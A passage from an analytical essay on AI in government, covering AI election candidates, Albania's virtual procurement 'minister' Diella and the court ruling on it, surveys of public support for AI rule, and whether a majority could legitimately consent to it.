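The AI would have collected and summarised opinions, people would have made the choice, and Endacott would have cast the vote. Britain's Electoral Commission said that the candidate was Endacott and he would be the member of Parliament if he won. No court could have made him keep his promise, because British MPs are free to vote as they like.

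VIC (Virtual Integrated Citizen) is the only one of the six whose backer said a machine would make all the decisions. Miller built it with OpenAI's ChatGPT and planned to give it the documents for each council meeting and act on its answers, attending the meetings and signing the papers himself. Matsuda, by contrast, had run an ordinary candidacy with a machine as its public face.

Chuck Gray, Wyoming's secretary of state, objected that state law requires a candidate to be a qualified elector, and that only a real person can be one. Local officials let Miller stand because he was a registered voter. The machine therefore couldn't legally hold office, but Miller could still have obeyed it if elected. OpenAI had more power over the plan than the state did, and shut down Miller's first version of VIC for breaking its rules against political campaigning.

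Candidates who offer AI as a tool have done much better. Takahiro Anno, a Japanese software engineer, ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024 with an AI avatar that answered questions about his programme. He always presented himself, rather than the avatar, as the candidate. He came fifth, with about 155,000 votes, and won a seat in the upper house of Japan's parliament in July 2025. This doesn't show that voters rejected the other candidates because of their AI, since most unknown independents also get very few votes.

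Another Japanese party, the Path to Rebirth, announced in September 2025 that an AI would become its leader. Its founder had resigned after the party failed to win any seats in that summer's elections. Koki Okumura, a doctoral student who had won the contest to replace him, said he would assist the AI. He said it would decide matters such as how to share the party's resources among its members, but would not tell them what to say or do in politics. An AI could really make decisions in that job because a party can organise itself much more freely than a state can. But the party had no seats, so leading it gave the AI no power over anyone outside the party.

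### Albania's AI minister

Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave an AI a government title without asking voters to choose it. He had won a fourth term in May 2025, and that summer he speculated in public about a digital minister and even a future AI prime minister. On 11 September he presented Diella, whose name means "sun", as a member of his new cabinet. EUISS (2025), the European Union's security research institute, gives Diella's title as State Minister for Artificial Intelligence, in charge of overseeing public procurement.

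According to Global Finance, Diella began earlier that year as a chatbot, developed with Microsoft, that helped citizens find documents and services on e-Albania, the government's website. The National Agency for Information Society, which runs the website, was responsible for the software. Diella's avatar is a woman in traditional Albanian dress, with the face and voice of the actress Anila Bisha.

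The new job was potentially much more powerful. Procurement is how a government chooses the companies that build its roads and supply its hospitals, and the European Union, which Albania hopes to join by 2030, had repeatedly criticised corruption in Albanian procurement. IntelliNews' *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet* reported that Rama promised to transfer procurement decisions to Diella gradually. Ministries would lose the power to award contracts, so officials could no longer take bribes for them. If he had done this fully, Diella would have made binding decisions over a large part of the state's spending.

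An AI that scores bids can't take a bribe, but officials can still rig a contract before the bidding starts by writing a specification that only one company can meet. Even a fair scorer will then choose that company. Bidders can also agree among themselves who should win, and whoever controls the software can change how it scores. Rama's plan would have reduced corruption only if somebody also watched for these abuses. Firstpost reported that, at the launch, the government had not disclosed how far humans would supervise the system.

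The legal documents were worded much more cautiously than the announcement. On 12 September President Bajram Begaj appointed Rama prime minister by decree. Tirana Times reported that the same decree gave Rama direct responsibility for Diella, a task AlgorithmWatch translates as "the establishment and functioning of the virtual Ministry of Artificial Intelligence Diella". A second decree, on 15 September, appointed the Council of Ministers. The president had therefore given Rama an extra duty rather than giving Diella a minister's powers.

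On 18 September Rama gave Diella the floor in parliament. The figure appeared on the chamber's screens and said in a synthetic voice, "I may not be human, but I am constitutional", according to DW. Opposition members shouted and banged on their desks, and the session ended after 25 minutes. The opposition boycotted the vote on the cabinet's programme, which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament, as Fortune (2025) reported. The programme covered the whole government, so the result is weak evidence of how many members wanted an AI minister. The opposition said the government would use Diella to hide corruption but did not explain how.

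In October 2025 Rama told an audience in Berlin that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 children, one for each Socialist member of parliament. The children would be AI assistants that took notes on debates and suggested replies to the opposition. By then the government was saying that Diella would work under human oversight. Andreas Schieder, the European Parliament's rapporteur on Albania, told Euronews (2025) that Diella was "about changing the perception of public administration" and sent a strong signal to foreign investors. He meant this as praise, but Diella could send that signal without deciding anything.

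In December 2025 a court put the director and deputy director of the agency behind Diella under house arrest while prosecutors investigated suspected rigging of the agency's tenders. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, called Diella a smokescreen for a scheme to embezzle public money. An investigation does not establish guilt, and wrongdoing at the agency would not prove that Rama created the minister to conceal it. But the case shows why taking the decision away from officials is not enough, because the people who build and run the machine are also officials who buy things for the state.

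### The case against Diella

Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party asked Albania's Constitutional Court to strike out the passages on Diella in both decrees. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure, and given the prime minister a responsibility, without any basis in the constitution or the law. The court considered the documents in May 2026 and rejected the request by a majority on 8 October. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) printed the announcement in full. The court examined three powers under which it might have heard the case, and found that none applied:

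- **Reviewing general rules.** The court can strike down rules that conflict with the constitution. These passages affected only the prime minister and did not by themselves create any new powers or structures, so they were not general rules.
- **Settling disputes between branches of government.** Only a party to such a dispute, or a body it directly harms, can bring one, and the 39 members were neither.
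- **Checking whether an officeholder is eligible.** Whatever the decrees called Diella, there was no actual constitutional officeholder to check.

The court published its full reasons on 9 November. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes its finding that the virtual minister is an artificial intelligence program without legal capacity or rights of its own. The rules on who may become a minister therefore don't apply to it. The court described Diella as a tool for processing procurement data, not a minister in the legal sense. It also found that Diella was not a ministry, since it had no staff structure, property or legal liability of its own. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck out the passages as unconstitutional.

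Rama's decrees remain in force, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026), but only because the court found that they had not made a machine a minister. Although the opposition lost, the court agreed with most of what it had argued. The ruling is also almost the reverse of Atkinson's argument that an AI could become a person and then pass the tests for office. The court never reached those tests because Diella wasn't a person.

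The dissenters' position is somewhat persuasive. If the decrees had no effect on who governs, there was little reason to keep words in them that suggested otherwise, and a government could use the majority's reasoning to give any program a grand title. But the majority also held that using AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers, or change who is responsible and accountable for using them, and this limit matters more than the title. A company that lost a tender could probably rely on it to challenge a contract that Diella had awarded without a human decision.

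### Diella at the end of 2026

People were still running Albania's procurement in 2026. Faktor.al's *Rama çon drejtor të tenderave njeriun e tij* (2026) reported that Jonaid Myzyri became director of the Centralised Purchasing Operator, which buys goods and services for other public bodies, in June after the previous director resigned.

Diella was still publicly called a minister after the court's ruling. On 17 November, eight days after the court published its reasons, the government presented a new model of centralised procurement. The public broadcaster reported in its headline that "Minister Diella" had presented it (Kalemi, 2026, *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*).

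At the same event, Rama announced a second avatar, Gjoni, that would soon handle a range of procurement tasks. He hoped that once the two avatars had much more control over the process, bidders would believe that winners had won fairly and losers had deserved to lose. But according to Gazeta Shqip's *Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni”, kryeministri Rama zbulon rolin që do të ketë*, he also said that losers would be able to check the records of each tender by hand, and that people would still make the decisions. Fourteen months earlier, he had promised to transfer those decisions to Diella.

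The manual checks are the best part of the new plan. John Danaher objected to government by algorithm because citizens can't follow its reasons, and a company that can read the whole record of a tender can dispute something specific. The records would need to include both the software's recommendation and the official's decision, or outsiders couldn't tell whether the official had done more than sign off on the recommendation.

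That matters because Rama wants the avatars to do more of the work while humans still make the decisions. With hundreds of tenders to approve, officials would be prone to automation bias, and Albania could end up with an AI that effectively awards its contracts. The court's ruling would then be much less useful to a losing bidder, because a human would have signed every contract.

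## Do people want to be governed by an AI?

Edi Rama gave Albania an AI minister without asking Albanians whether they wanted one. In polls across dozens of other countries, support for giving an AI power over public decisions has ranged from under 4 percent to 75 percent, but the questions differed so much that few of these figures are directly comparable.

### Two European polls

The best-known figure comes from IE University in Spain, which surveyed 2,576 adults in eight European countries in January 2019. Its *European Tech Insights 2019* (2019) reports that 25 percent of them were somewhat or totally in favour of "letting an artificial intelligence make important decisions about the running of the country".

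The university's press release, *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians*, turned this into a choice between AI and politicians. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) repeated the claim. But the question didn't mention politicians. It also didn't specify how many of the important decisions the AI would make, so someone who wanted software to set interest rates under a human prime minister could have answered yes.

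Support ranged from 19 percent in Portugal to 43 percent in the Netherlands. The eight national figures average 29 percent, not 25, perhaps because they leave out people who gave no answer. About 14 percent skipped another question in the survey. If the same share skipped this one, 29 percent of those who answered would be 25 percent of all respondents. The respondents came from a paid online panel. There were about 320 in each country, so sampling error alone could move a national figure by five points.

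In the same survey, 70 percent thought new technologies would do more harm than good unless properly controlled. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites two scholars who see a "digital paradox" in this. There may be no paradox, because 25 and 70 percent add up to only 95, so the two groups could be entirely different people.

In January 2021, IE University asked 2,769 adults in nine European countries, China and the United States how they would feel about having fewer members of parliament and giving those seats to an algorithm that "would have access to your data to maximise your interests". Its *European Tech Insights 2021* (2021) reports that 51 percent of Europeans were in favour, 16 percent of them strongly.

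The press release again went further, with the headline *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots*. The question was about replacing only some MPs, and it asked people to assume that the algorithm would serve their interests, which is the hardest thing to guarantee. The results also add up to 100 percent without any "don't know" answers, although between 11 and 41 percent of Europeans chose "I don't know" on other questions in the survey.

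IE also asked these people whether they would rather have a human or an AI decide on their welfare payments. Only about a third of Europeans chose the AI, even though the question first told them that AI is often more accurate than humans. Many apparently liked the idea of an algorithm in parliament more than that of one handling their own claim.

The questions asked in 2019 and 2021 were too different to show that support doubled. Support was 31 percent both times in Britain, went from 43 percent to 44 in the Netherlands, and rose from 26 percent to 66 in Spain. The offer to remove some politicians may have appealed to Spaniards much more than to the British, but it is impossible to be sure because both the questions and the panels differed.

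### American polls

The most direct poll on handover is American. Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 people, chosen to represent the country's adults, about the futures that AI companies describe as success. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, published the results on 28 November:

| Response | Share of Americans |
|---|---|
| Oppose legal rights for AI | 72% |
| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
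| View an AI-run future negatively | 67% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist at all | 45% |

These are Teslo's summaries of the answers, not the questions themselves, and a phrase such as "run by" could cover anything from President Claude to Alexander's God. Even so, only a very large wording effect would turn 59 or 68 percent into a minority.

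Teslo may be too quick to conclude that Americans are rejecting AI "gone right" and not only AI gone wrong. In March, Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) reported that 69 percent expected AI more intelligent than humans to be mostly harmful, and 17 percent mostly beneficial. Someone who doesn't believe that a superintelligence would be benevolent will refuse to live under one, even if they don't object in principle to rule by a machine. Alexander could therefore say that the poll measures doubts about alignment, whereas his argument assumes that the AI is aligned.

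The March presentation also shows how much wording can matter. Only 18 percent of Americans were optimistic when asked about the long-term impact of AI on society, compared with 44 percent when asked about the future development of AI. The share of pessimists hardly changed, at 39 and 41 percent, so optimism seems to depend on the question more than pessimism does. Blue Rose Research also tests which political videos gain support for Democrats, and it found that populist messages about AI worked better than those on other topics. Its questions therefore deserve a careful reading, but this work isn't a reason to dismiss its results.

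A poll of young Americans by Rasmussen and the Heartland Institute, a conservative think tank, found much more support. According to Beliefnet, 41 percent of the 1,496 likely voters surveyed, aged 18 to 39, supported giving an advanced AI system the authority to control most public policy decisions. Among conservatives, 55 percent did. Thirty-five percent of all respondents supported putting an AI in control of the world's largest militaries.

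Age probably explains some of the gap. In IE's 2021 survey, over 60 percent of Europeans aged 25 to 34 wanted to give seats to an algorithm, while most people over 55 opposed it. But the gap is hard to reconcile with what Americans of all ages think AI can do. *Public Attitudes on AI* (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2026) found that only 22.3 percent agreed that generative AI can make the right decisions without human supervision, and only 20.2 percent agreed that it can tell right from wrong.

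Unfamiliarity with AI doesn't seem to be why people reject AI rule. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72 percent of American adults have used a major AI tool, up from 50 percent in November 2024, but that they still prefer humans to make consequential decisions.

### If the AI would decide better

The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, runs online discussions called Global Dialogues, in which people answer questions about AI and vote on one another's reasons. The ninth round included 1,103 people in 69 countries. The organisation doesn't present them as a representative sample, since they all had reliable internet access and two thirds were under 35.

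| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| AI could make better decisions for them than their elected representatives | 36.6% |
| Want an AI to help them understand community issues while they decide | 49.7% |
| Want a human to make community decisions for them | 8.4% |
| Want an AI to make community decisions for them | 3.7% |
| Would let an AI represent their arguments at a meeting | 26.6% |
| Would let an AI attend a meeting in their place | 9.5% |
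| AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it decides more accurately | 65.8% |

Among the people who thought AI would decide better than their representatives, at most about one in ten wanted it to make their community's decisions. But hardly anyone wanted a human to make those decisions either, and elected governments make decisions for other people. So the 3.7 percent partly reflects a dislike of having anybody else decide. This gives only limited support to César Hidalgo and Liat Lavi's proposal to give every citizen a voting agent, because few participants would let an AI even attend a meeting for them.

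The answers about rules are better evidence against handover than anything in the Blue Rose poll, because respondents had to suppose that the AI was more accurate and nearly two thirds still refused. They were, in effect, drawing David Estlund's distinction between knowing better and being in charge. Some may have doubted that a law can be "accurate" at all, which would also be a reasonable ground for refusing.

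At least 45 percent of every demographic group agreed with one participant's explanation, that "we humans are the ones affected" and an AI isn't. This explanation is not fully convincing, because a human judge isn't affected by the sentences he passes either, yet 70.6 percent said that an AI should never set one. People may instead want a decision-maker who, like a human judge, could have been in their position.

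Collective Intelligence Project has published two different figures for the share of people who think AI would make better decisions than their representatives. *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* gives 38 percent for the sixth round and describes the finding as steady across every round so far. The organisation's review of 2025, *Democracy and AI*, gives 58 percent for a comparison with "local elected representatives". Perhaps people think less of local politicians, but a 20-point difference is hard to reconcile with a steady result.

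### When only the decision-maker changes

People answering a poll about AI government may each imagine something very different. An experiment can keep a decision the same and vary who makes it. Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, did this with the European Union's annual budget. In April 2019, 572 members of a German online panel read a description of how the EU decides its spending and saw the same chart of the result. Only the last paragraph of the description varied. In it, either politicians set the budget, an AI system set it alone, or the AI proposed it and politicians passed it.

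When the AI decided alone, participants rated the budget about a third of a point less acceptable on a five-point scale. They also rated the process less fair. Starke and Lünich had expected people to think the AI would be better at achieving the budget's goals, such as protecting the environment, but participants rated it slightly worse than the politicians, at 3.15 against 3.37.

When politicians passed the AI's proposal, people found the process as fair and the budget as acceptable as when politicians did everything themselves. They still felt that citizens had less say, though even the process run by politicians alone scored only 1.9 out of 5 for how far ordinary people could influence the decision.

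All these differences were small, and the volunteers were better educated than most Germans. Because the charts were identical, nobody saw the visibly better budget that a handoverist expects from an AI, which also limits what the experiment can show about an AI that governs better.

*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,198 people answered questions about decisions on tax, welfare and bail. Some read about human officials and others about AI's advantages. The rest read about AI with a warning that the government might become dependent on it, or that citizens might be unable to challenge its decisions or to assess them. Reading about greater efficiency raised people's trust in government but reduced their sense of control. The warnings sharply reduced both. Overall, 49 percent wanted their government to use less AI and 19 percent wanted it to use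 more.

### Why the answers differ

AI does best in comparisons with politicians, whom people tend to distrust. In the sixth round of Global Dialogues, people trusted their family doctors most and AI chatbots second, while elected representatives and civil servants were near the bottom. A respondent who prefers AI to politicians may be expressing frustration with politicians rather than support for AI. The comparison also makes AI look better by leaving out its developer. Agnew, the project's research director, reports that 56.6 percent of participants trust AI chatbots but only 34.6 percent trust AI companies, and an AI president would come from one of those companies.

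People are also much more willing to take an AI's advice than its orders. *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence* (Haesevoets, Verschuere, Van Severen and colleagues, 2024) reports three studies in Britain. Respondents wanted AI to have considerably less weight in public decisions than politicians, experts or citizens, and preferred it to have an advisory role. They minded its involvement less when the decision was not ideological. Danes' views also varied with the type of decision in the University of Southern Denmark's *Danes' support for AI in their interactions with the public sector*. A third would let an AI decide on a building permit, but only a fifth would let one make a diagnosis.

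*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* cites a 2024 study in which more than 60 percent of people approved of giving AI a quarter of the weight in a decision and politicians the rest. If that meant 25 votes in a parliament of 100, the AI would need the support of only 26 of the 75 politicians to pass anything. People who think of a quarter as a minor role might not approve of an AI that usually prevailed.

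Answers vary greatly between countries. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a survey covering 142 countries that found a divide between East and West in attitudes to AI decision-making. In IE's 2021 survey, 75 percent of Chinese respondents wanted to give parliamentary seats to an algorithm, while 60 percent of Americans opposed it. But Chinese citizens don't directly elect their national legislature, whereas Americans would have been giving up representatives they could vote out.

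The date probably matters too, though this is harder to show. In 2019 few people had talked to a capable AI system. By autumn 2026 Americans were hearing constantly about the risks. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported that 64 percent thought so. Blue Rose's figure in March was 57 percent, but the rise may not be real because the pollsters differ. The steady results from Global Dialogues suggest that opinions about AI and politicians have changed less than news coverage of AI has.

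Elections are a harder test of public support than surveys. In Tama, the "AI mayor" candidate received 516 votes in 2022, about an eighth of his 2018 total.

### Whether a majority could authorise AI rule

Opinion could still change, especially if an AI had run something important well for years. If 60 percent of a country's voters then approved an AI president for a fixed term in a fair referendum, the AI would have much the same right to govern for that term as an elected human president. The other 40 percent wouldn't have consented, but people who vote against a winning human candidate don't consent either, and both groups could try again at the next election.

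A vote for permanent rule is different, because the people who agreed to it would gradually die. Thomas Jefferson made this argument about all laws in a 1789 letter to James Madison. "The earth belongs in usufruct to the living", he wrote, meaning that each generation may use it but not dispose of it. He calculated from mortality tables that most of the adults alive at any time would be dead in about 19 years, and proposed that every constitution should expire after that time.

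People live longer now, but a narrow majority wouldn't last even that long. Assume that everyone votes from 18 to 80 and that there are equally many voters of every age. About one in 62 is then replaced each year. The 60 percent who voted yes would make up less than half of the electorate after little more than ten years:

0.6 × (1 − 10.5/62) ≈ 0.498

The new voters haven't consented to the AI until they are asked, even though they might like it too. The surveys suggest that young people are more open to being governed by an AI, and a government that is sure of their approval loses nothing by holding another vote.

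The best objection is that people already live under arrangements they never chose and can't leave. Texans voted to join the United States in 1845, and in 1869 the Supreme Court ruled that a state can't leave the Union on its own. No living Texan agreed to this, yet few people deny that the federal government has a right to rule them. So permanence alone can't make AI rule illegitimate. But Texans vote for the president and Congress and can help to amend the Constitution, whereas people under a permanent AI ruler couldn't replace their government.

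In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a man can't validly sell himself into slavery, because the principle of freedom can't require him to be "free not to be free". A comfortable life under an AI would be unlike slavery in most respects, but choosing it would share the feature that concerned Mill here, because people would lose the power to decide the matter again. A majority that made this choice would also be giving away other people's freedom as well as its own.

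Consent also requires a real choice. The employee whom Teslo quotes believes that a superintelligence will take over whatever people do. If voters believed this too, a yes vote would show only that they preferred the friendlier machine. The 45 percent of Americans who want no superintelligent agents at all would be unable to express that preference by voting.

### Taking consent back

Most people want to be able to change their minds about AI. In the sixth round of Global Dialogues, around eight in ten respondents preferred AI agents that ask permission in high-stakes matters, even if this makes the agents slower. A country could respect that wish by holding regular votes on an AI president, but the rules for those votes would need care.

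A constitution might require 60 percent of the vote to approve an AI president, since it is such a large change. If it also required 60 percent to remove one, the AI could stay in office with the support of only 41 percent. Requiring the AI to win 60 percent again at every vote would prevent this, but 41 percent of voters could then dismiss an AI government that most people still wanted. A simple majority for renewal is a reasonable compromise, provided that the ballot names a human government that is ready to take over.

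An AI's success in government could make elections a weaker check on it, even if the rules stayed the same. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* warns that early benefits can hide a growing dependence on AI. In its experiment, hearing about efficiency raised people's trust in the government even though it also made them feel less in control. Voters might therefore keep renewing an AI's authority while losing the ability to manage without it.

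A vote can also renew a ruler's approval without giving voters a way to remove him. Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte seized full power in France in December 1851 and held a referendum that month, with much of the country under martial law. About 7.4 million people voted yes and about 650,000 voted no. A year later voters agreed to make him emperor. In May 1870 they approved his constitutional reforms by more than four to one, but no ballot in those years had offered them a different ruler. His reign ended that September, after the Prussian army captured him at Sedan.
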